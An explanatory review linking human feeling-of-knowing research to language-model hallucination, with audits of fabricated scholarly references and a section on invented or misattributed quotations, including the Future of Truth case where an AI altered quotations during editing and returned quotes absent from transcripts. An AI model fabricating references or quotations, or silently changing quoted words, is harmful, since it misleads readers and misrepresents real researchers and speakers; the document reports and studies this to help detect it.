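A pair agrees if the person had rated the question they got right higher than the one they got wrong. Suppose someone rated three questions they later got right at 80, 60 and 30, and two they got wrong at 50 and 20. Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so gamma is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Gamma is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses.

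Hart thought people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory even when they cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. The monitor would save people from searching for answers they have not stored. Tests of small language models found little sign of one for facts about familiar subjects.

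### Familiar parts of a question

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested whether a quick feeling of knowing requires any access to the answer in memory. They showed participants two-digit arithmetic problems, repeating some many times, and gave them 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. According to Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, participants who chose to retrieve had 1.4 seconds to start answering, too short for a calculation, while those who chose to calculate had 20 seconds. Correct retrievals earned a much larger reward.

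The choices were usually sensible. But Reder and Ritter switched the operators on some practised problems, so that someone who had practised 25 + 39 might see 25 × 39. Participants chose retrieval for the switched problems as often as for the originals, although they had never learned the new answers.

Participants might still have been searching their memory. A person who sees 25 × 39 could recall 64, the answer to the practised sum 25 + 39, and feel that they know the answer. To rule this out, Schunn and colleagues made problems familiar while mostly withholding the answers. They used multiplication and an invented operation called "sharp". A quarter of the 252 trials used problems that participants got to answer only about two times in seven. The rest of the time, the problem disappeared as soon as the participant had chosen between retrieving and calculating.

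The 20 participants whose data were analysed chose retrieval more often the longer they had been exposed to a problem. At equal exposure, they chose it as often for the rarely answered problems as for the ordinary ones, even though they knew the answers to only 9.6% of the rarely answered problems, compared with 25.9% of the others.

The rewards may have encouraged some failed attempts at retrieval. A correct retrieval earned 50 points, a correct calculation earned 5 and a wrong answer earned nothing. Participants got about 90% of their multiplication calculations right, so calculating earned about 4.5 points on average. Trying to retrieve the answer therefore gave a higher expected score whenever the chance of success was above about 9%. Similarly, benchmarks that give no points for "I don't know" encourage language models to guess. But the rewards do not explain why seeing a problem without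 its answer made people choose retrieval more often.

Schunn and colleagues also simulated the choice on a computer. The simulation has a node for each number, each operator and each practised problem. When a problem appears, each of its parts starts with an activation of 50 and divides it among the problem nodes linked to it. The most active problem node determines the feeling of knowing:

P(retrieve) = N[(A − T) ÷ 45]

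A is that node's activation, including a base strength that grows with practice. T is the person's threshold, which the researchers set between 30 and 200 for each participant. N is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the value in brackets.

Suppose that a person with a threshold of 80 has practised 23 × 14 until its base strength is 40. As in the experiment, each number appears in two problems and each operator in eight. If all the links are equally strong, the simulation gives these results:

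| Problem shown | Activation sent to the node for 23 × 14 | Total | Chance of choosing retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 14 | 25 + 25 + 6.25 | 96.25 | 64% |
| 23 + 14 | 25 + 25 | 90 | 59% |
| 23 × 31 (31 is new) | 25 + 6.25 | 71.25 | 42% |

Switching the operator has little effect because an operator divides its activation among eight problems. With the same total of 90, a more cautious person with a threshold of 180 has a 2% chance of choosing retrieval.

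### Priming the question or the answer

Word-pair experiments gave similar results. In the first two of four experiments in Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, people learned pairs of words. One word, the cue, later served as the question, and the other, the target, was the answer. People either read each target or generated it themselves. Half of the cues also appeared in a separate task in which people rated words for pleasantness, which made those cues more familiar without teaching people anything more about the answers.

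| What the experimenters did | Recall of the answer | Feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Had people generate the target instead of reading it | Rose | Did not change |
| Used the cue in the pleasantness task | Did not change | Rose |

The third experiment used general-knowledge questions and gave less clear results, because extra exposure to either the cue or the target raised the feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe designed the fourth to fix problems in the third, and in it only exposure to the cue had an effect.

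Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, describe a further test from 1993, in which Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim had people learn two lists of word pairs. For example, "ocean–ladder" might appear on the first list and "ocean–violin" on the second. When people could not recall an answer from the second list, their feeling of knowing was stronger if its cue had also appeared on the first list. Repeating the answers instead of the cues had no such effect.

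However, in one of these experiments, making cues more familiar also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. A familiar cue may therefore raise the feeling of knowing by bringing more material to mind.

Familiarity also affects how readily people admit that they do not know. Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite studies by Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) and by Klin, Guzman and Levine (1997) that asked participants questions they could not answer. When the researchers made the questions more familiar, participants took longer to reply "don't know" and more often wrongly claimed to know the answer. Of the results from human experiments, this is the closest to a misfire in a language model.

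### How much comes to mind

Koriat attributes the feeling of knowing to accessibility. He argues that people cannot inspect their memory directly, so they try to retrieve the answer and judge whether they know it by how much comes to mind and how easily. Incorrect information counts as much as correct information, because people cannot tell them apart.

An earlier experiment by Blake (1973) seemed to support this idea. People memorised three letters, such as LBN, and later tried to recall them. The share who felt they would recognise the full set rose from 32% when they recalled no letters to 73% when they recalled two. But Blake made everyone give three letters and counted only the correct ones, so his result did not explain how people could know which of their letters were right.

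Koriat used four-letter strings, such as TLBN, and let people report only as many letters as they could remember. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot, the feeling of knowing rose with the number of both wrong and right letters. The number of letters a person reported predicted later recognition (gamma 0.58) about as well as the person's own judgment did (0.55).

These judgments are usually accurate because most of what comes to mind is correct. Koriat illustrates this with a simple rule, in which people decide that they know an answer if any reasonable answer comes to mind. The table applies the rule to two made-up sets of 100 questions:

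| | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer comes to mind | 60 | 5 |
| A wrong answer comes to mind | 10 | 45 |
| Nothing comes to mind | 30 | 50 |
| Share of "I know this" judgments that are right | 86% | 10% |

The person follows the same rule in both columns, but in the second it produces mostly false confidence.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot give an example of a misleading question. When researchers asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in, nobody answered correctly (Connecticut), and 42% named a wrong state, with nine different states among the wrong answers. Participants who gave no answer still had a strong feeling of knowing. Yale was presumably a familiar name to many of them, so they were in much the same position as a language model that recognises Marie Curie but does not know who her first landlady was.

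### Familiarity first, then search

Koriat and Levy-Sadot combine the two accounts. They propose that a question's familiarity has an early effect and determines whether a person searches memory. What the search brings to mind then affects the judgment. If the question is unfamiliar, the person hardly searches, so the amount a search could have found has little effect on the judgment.

They tested this with general-knowledge questions, separately varying how familiar the questions were and how much they brought to mind. Both raised the feeling of knowing, but the amount that came to mind mattered mostly for familiar questions. The pattern appeared again when people delayed their judgments but not when they judged immediately, as expected if the search takes time.

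Metcalfe and Finn (2008), in *Familiarity and Retrieval Processes in Delayed Judgments of Learning*, propose a similar division between familiarity and retrieval in how people judge whether they have learned something. They suggest that judgments based on familiarity are faster, and that only those based on retrieval should become better at predicting later memory.

### Comparing people with language models

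| Finding in people | Closest finding in language models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cues raise the feeling of knowing without improving recall | Strengthening familiarity signals makes some models answer when they would have declined | Well in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-4-12B, poorly in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Wrong letters raise the feeling of knowing | Wrong answers that often appear near the subject get a higher probability | Well for confidence, unknown for declining |
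| What comes to mind matters mostly when the question is familiar | Gemma 2's attention heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones | Partly, since nobody has tested the two steps together |
| People have different thresholds for choosing retrieval | Models with similar familiarity signals decline at very different rates | Well, although the thresholds have different origins |

The evidence on how language models decide to decline a question fits the cue-familiarity account more closely. Haiku replied differently about Batson and Karpathy when only the name changed, and the models that Li and Shi questioned seemed to judge their own knowledge by fame.

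The interventions on Haiku and Gemma-4-12B resemble the pleasantness task because they strengthened a sense of familiarity without supplying the missing fact. But the task only made people read a word again, a much gentler change than the Haiku interventions. Che and Li's swap test is the strongest evidence against a general parallel, because making unknown names look known had little effect on how often Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer.

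The accessibility account better describes the wrong answer itself. The models that Ni and colleagues tested were more confident in a wrong answer about a film or song when the answer was strongly associated with the title. But this result covers only answers that the models gave, so it does not show that having a lot of associated material makes a model less likely to decline to answer.

The two accounts are hard to separate because a famous name is both familiar and linked to a lot of material. Experiments that strengthen a familiarity signal may also bring up more of that material, as steering the known-name feature in Gemma 2 seemed to. The same doubt applies to human memory, since Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim found that familiar cues also led people to give more answers.

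Schunn and colleagues did not design their simulation for famous people, and it fits them poorly. A node in the simulation divides its activation among all its links. Each number had only a few links, but a name linked to thousands of facts would send very little activation to each one. A question about Curie's landlady would therefore produce only a weak feeling of knowing, unless something in memory had strong links to both Curie and landladies. In Haiku, recognising a name seems to suppress declining to answer even without such an overlap.

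### Search, blanks and training

People can search their memory before they answer. Nelson and colleagues found that people searched longer when they had a stronger feeling of knowing, at least on questions where they offered no guess. A language model that answers without "thinking" has no comparable pause.

Thinking lets a model do something like this search, but its effect on whether models declined to answer differed between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's models, so taking longer to judge does not always make a model more cautious.

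People also sometimes recall nothing, which matters for Koriat's rule. A language model always computes probabilities for its next token, so some answer is always available, and a model following the rule literally would answer every question as if it knew. The nearest equivalent of recalling nothing is probably having probabilities spread thinly over many answers, but the human experiments do not establish how thin the spread must be before a model declines to answer.

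In the simulation, the threshold for choosing retrieval is a trait of the person, but in a language model it depends heavily on what developers reward during post-training. This probably explains why only Gemma-4-12B declined often in Brzezinka's larger test. A person's willingness to say "I don't know" also depends on learning and rewards, but none of the human experiments here included anything equivalent to Meta's refusal training for Llama 3.

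Researchers could run Hart's procedure on a language model by asking it for each fact, having it rate whether it would recognise the answer, and then giving it a multiple-choice question in a new chat. Gamma would show whether the ratings follow the facts the model holds or only the fame of their subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared recall with recognition but did not ask the models to predict whether they would recognise the answer, and Li and Shi asked about subjects instead of facts.

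A version of the pleasantness task would test cue familiarity without access to a model's internal numbers. One group of prompts would begin with neutral text that names the subject several times but contains no information about the requested fact. Another would mention the answer among other words, without linking it to the subject. On the cue-familiarity account, the first group should make models decline less often without making them more accurate. A null result would be ambiguous because a few mentions in a prompt may barely change a signal that formed during training on thousands of documents.

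The comparison does not predict how often a given model will fabricate details, whether larger models will do so less often, or which training would help. It also does little to predict which false detail will appear, because Koriat's account explains only why wrong material can produce confidence.

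## Citation audits: papers that real researchers never wrote

Scholarly references are among the easiest fabricated details to count, because a paper either exists or it doesn't, and public catalogues list most real papers. Researchers have counted false references by asking models for references and looking each one up, and by checking the reference lists of published papers.

A false reference can credit a real researcher with a paper that does not exist, or credit an existing paper to people who did not write it. Most audits start by searching for the title, so they seldom report how many invented titles were credited to real researchers.

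### ChatGPT in 2023

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year university courses, such as the purpose of Stonehenge. The 84 reviews cited 636 works, which Walters and Wilder looked up in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and publishers' websites. They counted a work as real if both its title and authors matched or nearly matched. By this standard, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

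Only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that does not exist. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, and GPT-3.5 also invented the book for 57% of its invented chapters. The published tables record whether the journal or book was real, but not whether the author was. Naser (2026) writes in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that the fabricated entries often combined real author names with fictitious titles, but gives no count.

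### Newer models without web search

Naser's own audit covers ten models, most of them small or mid-sized, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They produced 69,557 references on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. Software compared each reference with three scholarly databases and scored the best match:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

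A reference that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates could be too high or too low. Of the references that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and 71 turned out to be real. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the overall rate from 42% to 17%. But the totals appear to include prompts in which the model only had to choose papers from a list of real ones. When models had to recall papers unaided, 55% of references failed if the prompt asked for classic papers and 74% if it asked for recent ones.

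The score also fails to catch some references that credit the wrong people. A reference with the exact title and year of a real paper but no correct author scores 100 × (0.6 + 0 + 0.2) = 80, so it passes.

Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 replies to prompts that told the models not to cite anything. Naser concludes from this that models invent references only when someone asks for them, but the result mostly shows that the models followed the instruction.

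Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the newest test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026 and could not search the web. The researchers used software to look up each suggested title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, then checked every possible match by hand. They counted refusals separately from other replies.

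Of 24,518 replies, 55.4% had a title that matched no paper, and 14.9% were correct in every field. Among replies from the five models released in 2026, 35.3% had a title that matched no paper, and 31.8% were correct in every field. Fifty of the passages contained a fabricated reference when they were published, but the models rarely reproduced it and usually made up a different one.

Even when a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the author list was wrong nearly half the time. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the coauthors. Models that found real papers equally often differed greatly in this respect:

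| Model | Replies naming a real paper with a working identifier | Author list correct, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Only two models declined often, Claude Opus 4.8 (52.1% of the time) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (14.9%). Opus 4.8 invented a paper 10.2% of the time. Among replies that either declined or invented a paper, Opus 4.8 invented one in 16%, compared with 97% for all 26 models together. Most of these models evidently could not produce a correct reference but gave a reference anyway.

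### Models with web search

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash web search and asked them to cite 931 real papers in BibTeX, a standard format for reference entries. Each prompt named the paper and its first author, so the test measures how accurately a model describes an existing paper, not how often it invents one.

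Only 50.9% of the 2,793 entries were correct in every field. Individual fields were correct 92.7% of the time for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although the models nearly always searched. Most errors were omissions, and 1.8% of fields were entirely invented.

The first author's surname, which the prompt supplied, was correct in 90.7% of entries, and all the authors' surnames were correct in 79.6%. Of the 310 entries that met only the first criterion, about a third left out coauthors, 27% only formatted a name differently, and 23% (about 2.5% of all entries) listed mostly other people's names. Models therefore seem to credit the wrong people much less often when they can search.

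Invented papers still appear in ordinary use. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the default version of the chatbot fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1%, when answering questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. Fewer than half of its references were entirely correct.

### Invented references in print

Authors can catch false references before they publish, so the rates in published papers are far lower. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They searched for each title in two scholarly databases, used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were not academic works, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

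Some real references always fail such a search because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues treated the share that failed before large language models spread in late 2022 as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it. Their estimates for August 2025 are:

| Collection | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
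| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law papers) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Peer review removed few such references. When the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

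The audit by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to showing how often invented references list real researchers as authors. They matched the names in arXiv references to researchers' publication profiles, accepting a match only if the citing paper was on a similar subject to the researcher's own work. Names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match than names in real ones. For example, if 90% of names in real references matched, about 70% of those in invented ones would.

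Real researchers named in fabricated references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The valid references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. Models probably favour well-known researchers whether or not the cited paper exists.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted 741,656 references, selected those that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, and flagged 4,104 whose titles did not closely match any in four databases. The researchers then checked each paper with flagged references by hand, stopping at the first invented one, so the audit does not give a total number of invented references. They found at least one in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%)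 and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). They did not count how many invented references named real researchers.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 invented references from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had found them in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned with its software, and had confirmed them by hand.

| Main fault | References | What it looks like |
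|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | Authors, title and publication details all invented |
| Partial corruption | 27 | Real details mixed with false ones |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | The link leads to a different real paper |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | The author is "Firstname Lastname" |
| Plausible title | 1 | An invented title that suits the field |

Several of these groups include real names. One partly corrupted entry lists Mario Paolone and eight other power engineers, who published together in 2020 under a different title. The plausible title, a study of the inner workings of GPT-2, is credited to "Nanda, N.", probably Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the research on subject heads described earlier. The partly corrupted group also includes real papers with false authors, so not all of its 27 entries credit real people with imaginary papers.

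Ansari sorted all 100 references alone and gave each a main and a secondary fault. The headline finding that every reference combined several faults is therefore probably a result of this method.

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) audited 113,588 references from 5,225 computing education papers published since 2021. It was released in September 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference. The researchers used software to compare the references with the Association for Computing Machinery's catalogue, narrowed the mismatches to 464 suspicious entries, and searched for those by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained information they could show to be false.

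Thirty references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026, met this standard. Thirteen matched no real paper. The other 17 had a real title but at least some false authors. One entry credited David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox with "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be". The paper exists and all three are prominent in the field, but none of them wrote it.

Crediting a real paper to the wrong people may therefore be at least as common as inventing one. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) also suggests this. In four sets of conference proceedings from 2025, 38 references were untraceable and 46 had mostly wrong authors, while the 2021 papers contained no references of either kind.

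### One entry, field by field

Another entry from the computing education audit shows how an invented paper can acquire a real author. It appeared in a 2025 conference paper.

| Field | What the entry contains | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Andrew Luxton-Reilly, with "et al." between his first name and surname | A real researcher in the field, who co-wrote the audit |
| Title | "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" | No such paper |
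| Conference | The 51st ACM Technical Symposium on Computer Science Education | A real conference |
| Year | 2020 | The correct year for that conference |
| Pages | 36–42 | No paper in those proceedings starts on page 36 |

When a model writes an entry like this, the topic alone makes some names likely, because a researcher who has written many papers on computing education appears alongside the field's vocabulary throughout the training text. The model can produce that name without having stored any particular paper. It can produce the conference's name just as easily, because the conference publishes much of the field's work.

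A title is correct only if every word is. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each word of a partly remembered seven-word title right, it will reproduce the whole title only 21% of the time (0.8⁷), whereas a well-known surname requires only one correct choice. The author usually comes first in a reference, so the model writes the title as a continuation of the name. The title therefore suits that person's field, as did the paper that Haiku wrongly credited to Karpathy.

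For highly cited papers, a model may reproduce the title more easily than the author list. Other papers repeat the title in their reference lists, but in running text they usually name only the first author, followed by "et al." The training text therefore connects the coauthors' names with the paper less often, which probably explains why the models that Topaz and colleagues tested often kept the first author and invented the rest.

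### Who introduced the error

Authors seldom report how they compiled a paper's references, so an audit can't show whether they used a language model, which one, or whether it could search the web. Invented references on arXiv are more common in subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). This supports a general link to language models but doesn't show that a model produced any particular reference.

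Some of the false entries may be human errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the catalogue. In 229 of them, the published paper was correct and the catalogue was wrong. In another 225, the author list was wrong, most often because a name was missing, a mistake people can make as easily as models.

People also copy references from each other. Ansari traced one invented computer-vision paper to an early version of another preprint, whose authors later removed the reference. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false entry from that preprint, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves. Sakai and colleagues warn that Google Scholar and reference-management software can supply false entries too, so they advise against penalising authors for an invented reference alone. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar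 entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

Tests that prompt a model directly avoid these problems, because the researchers know the model and its settings. But they don't show how many false references authors remove before publication.

### Catching invented references

One way to check a reference is to question the model that produced it. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Ayush Agrawal, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed doing this indirectly, for example by giving the model the title in several separate chats and asking each time who wrote it. The answers should agree if the paper exists, but will tend to name different people if the model invented the title. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), the check lowered the false discovery rate, the share of accepted references that are invented, by 20–30%. The tests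 used GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which invented about half or more of their references, so many invented references would still have passed the check.

Checking whether a model names the same authors each time is probably least reliable for famous researchers. If a title suits one leading figure in a small field, the model may name that person every time. Cheang and colleagues similarly found that comparing repeated answers helped little with errors that draw on real information about the subject.

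Naser tested repeating the whole request. The databases confirmed 28.6% of the titles that a model gave in only one of three attempts and 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was more informative, with the databases confirming 16.5% of the titles that came from one model and 95.6% of those that came from three or more. These figures may be too favourable if they include the prompts in which every model chose from the same list of real papers. Filtering by agreement would also discard real papers that only one model cites.

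Naser also trained a classifier on the text of the references alone. Its AUROC was 0.88, and averaged 0.83 for models left out of its training. Invented references listed slightly fewer authors, and 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones.

Looking up titles in a database is more reliable but raises many false alarms, because nearly all references in published papers are real. The hand checks by Sakai and colleagues show how the number of flagged references in a paper changes the odds:

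| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Share with a confirmed invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

An editor who checked only papers with four or more flags would waste little effort but would miss 236 of the 295 affected papers.

Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib to replace the citation entries a language model writes with database records. Given a paper's DOI (a permanent identifier) or web address, it fetches the entry from publishers' data without using a language model. They tried a one-step version, in which the model searched the web and called the tool while writing the entry. They also tried a two-step version, in which the model wrote an entry first, software fetched the record, and the model then used the record to correct its entry.

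| | Web search only | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fields correct | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fields correct | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fields correct | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% |
| Correct fields made wrong | – | 4.8% | 0.8% |

With two steps, the share of error-free entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The gain would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the two-step software already had each paper's correct web address or DOI, which someone with a doubtful reference may not have. The researchers also used clibib to build much of their answer key, which gave the tool an advantage in matching it.

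An invented paper has no record to fetch, so an empty result is a warning sign. But in the one-step test, where every paper was real, 11% of look-ups also came back empty.

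## Quotations: invented and inherited

Quoting someone means claiming that they used those exact words and that they used them in a particular place. Both claims are harder to check than a reference. Catalogues list most scholarly papers, but no catalogue lists every sentence a famous person has said or written, so failing to find a quotation is weaker evidence of fabrication than failing to find a paper.

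A quotation from a language model can be false in three main ways. The model can invent a sentence and attribute it to someone. It can repeat a saying that people had already credited to the wrong person. Or it can reproduce someone's real words but name the wrong book, speech or interview as the source. Readers cannot tell these errors apart by looking at the quotation.

### How each kind arises

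A request for a quotation gives the model a name, a topic and an opening quotation mark, which make some words much more likely than others. The model can then write a quotation without having stored any sentence by that person. Other writers mostly describe a well-known thinker's views in their own words, so a model can learn the views far better than the wording. When the model invents a quotation this way, the result is a profile-consistent error, because it fits what is widely known about the speaker.

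Exact wording is also hard to reproduce because every word must be right, as with the title of a paper. A model with a 99% chance of getting each word right will reproduce a 53-word passage exactly only 59% of the time. A partly memorized quotation will therefore often come out as a near copy, with a few words replaced by synonyms.

A language model can misattribute a quotation without inventing anything, by repeating an error in its training text. Suppose 10,000 training documents name an author for a saying, and 9,500 of them name the wrong person. A calibrated base model will then name the wrong person about 95% of the time. Training a model to decline when it lacks a fact would not prevent this error, because the model has learned an answer.

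A model can attribute a real quotation to the wrong source because the words and their origin are separate facts. Websites may repeat a remark from a radio interview without naming the programme, while the speaker's name appears in thousands of documents beside the title of her best-known book. The model may then learn the remark but not its source, and the book is the most likely guess.

### The Future of Truth

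In May 2026, the American media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, with a foreword by the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. Rosenbaum (2026) recalls in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that five days after the book came out, a New York Times reporter asked him about a line credited to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later the story was on the newspaper's front page.

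The Times found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it examined. Its report, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, includes replies from four of the people Rosenbaum had quoted:

| Person | What Rosenbaum printed | The person's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing an AI language model to a mirror | She never said it |
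| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two sentences about emotions and truth, credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* | They are not in the book, and they are wrong |
| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | A real remark, credited to her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | She said it in a radio interview in 2023 |
| Lee McIntyre, who studies the philosophy of science | A real phrase joined to an invented one | The ideas fit his work, but he knew of no occasion when he had used the second phrase |

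The subject of the Swisher passage suits her, since she writes about technology companies, but she complained that it made her sound stiff. Barrett objected to the content. One sentence attributed to her began "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth". She replied that emotions are not reactions at all, that she tends to avoid the concept of truth, and that there are no emotional or social signals as such, because the brain creates their meaning. The invented sentences are on Barrett's topic but express a common view of emotion that she rejects. A general reader or an editor would have little reason to doubt them.

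Broussard thought her case was either an AI hallucination or a misattribution. A person working from muddled notes could easily make the same mistake, so her case is weaker evidence about language models than Swisher's.

Rosenbaum had stated in the book's acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude. He accepted responsibility at once and gave a fuller account in *Fortune* in October. The book has more than 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing with over 4,000 tracked changes, yet 26 quotations were faulty. He says the early hallucinations were easy to spot because they came with dead links, false identifiers or no source, but the ones that read smoothly stayed in. He also says the AI "fixed" some quotations during 15 months of editing.

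This explanation is plausible. When an author asks a model to polish a chapter, the request also covers the quotations unless the author excludes them. The model can then alter a quotation even when the text it was given has the correct words. According to the discussion of *The Future of Truth* in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, Rosenbaum had seen something similar when he gave ChatGPT transcripts and asked for five good quotes from each. Some of the quotes it returned were not in the transcripts.

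Comparing the drafts could test his account. If a quotation was correct in an early draft and wrong in a later one, the error came in during editing. If it was wrong from the start, the error came from the research. Editing could easily explain the changed half of McIntyre's line, but it can explain Swisher's passage only if an earlier draft contained something she actually said.

The count also varies. *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), the page for a podcast interview that November, mentions about 20 AI-fabricated quotations that got past some 30 people who worked on the book. The lower figure may leave out real sentences attributed to the wrong source. Dividing either number by the 400 citations would not give an error rate, since many of those citations presumably support facts rather than quotations.

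Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page check, confirmed Swisher's new quotation with her, and published a revised edition. His *Fortune* article still contains a doubtful quotation. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply with the credit "ChatGPT, OpenAI". He may have quoted the chatbot exactly, but its reply is not a statement by the company.

### Sayings that people got wrong first

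The English author Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote the famous line about disapproving of what someone says but defending to the death their right to say it. She used it in *The Friends of Voltaire* (1906) to sum up the attitude of Voltaire, the French Enlightenment writer. She put the line in quotation marks, and readers took the words for his own. In 1943 the scholar Burdette Kinne published a letter in which Hall said that the expression was hers and apologised for the quotation marks.

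People also attribute sayings by unknown speakers to famous ones. Many credit Einstein with defining insanity as doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting different results. Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, traced the saying to addiction recovery groups in 1981, 26 years after Einstein died.

A model that credits these lines to Voltaire and Einstein is repeating text in its training data. But the corrections are also widely published, so a model may have stored both the false credit and the true one, and which it gives may depend on how the question is worded. "What did Voltaire say about free speech?" may prompt the false line, while "Did Voltaire really say this?" resembles the articles that correct it.

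In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Misquotations are one of its 38 categories. Across the whole test, the best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Models would show this pattern if they inherited mistakes from human writing, since a model that imitates that writing more closely would also reproduce more of its common mistakes.

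Those results describe models from before ChatGPT. The questions and answers have been public since then, so a newer model has probably seen them in training, and a high score today would reveal little about how the model handles other sayings. A better test for a 2026 model would use misattributed sayings whose corrections appear in only a few specialist sources. It would also ask about each saying twice, once neutrally and once expressing doubt.

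Language models can also create new false quotations like the one attributed to Voltaire. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that the New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as his own words. As with Hall's line, someone had put quotation marks around a summary, whether fair or not.

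### How often assistants alter quotations

For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), BBC journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and let them use the BBC's website. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were either altered or missing from the article. The assistants could read the articles, so gaps in the models' stored knowledge explain few of these errors.

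The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC repeated the exercise with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. Both figures cover far more than quotations, so they are not comparable with the 13%.

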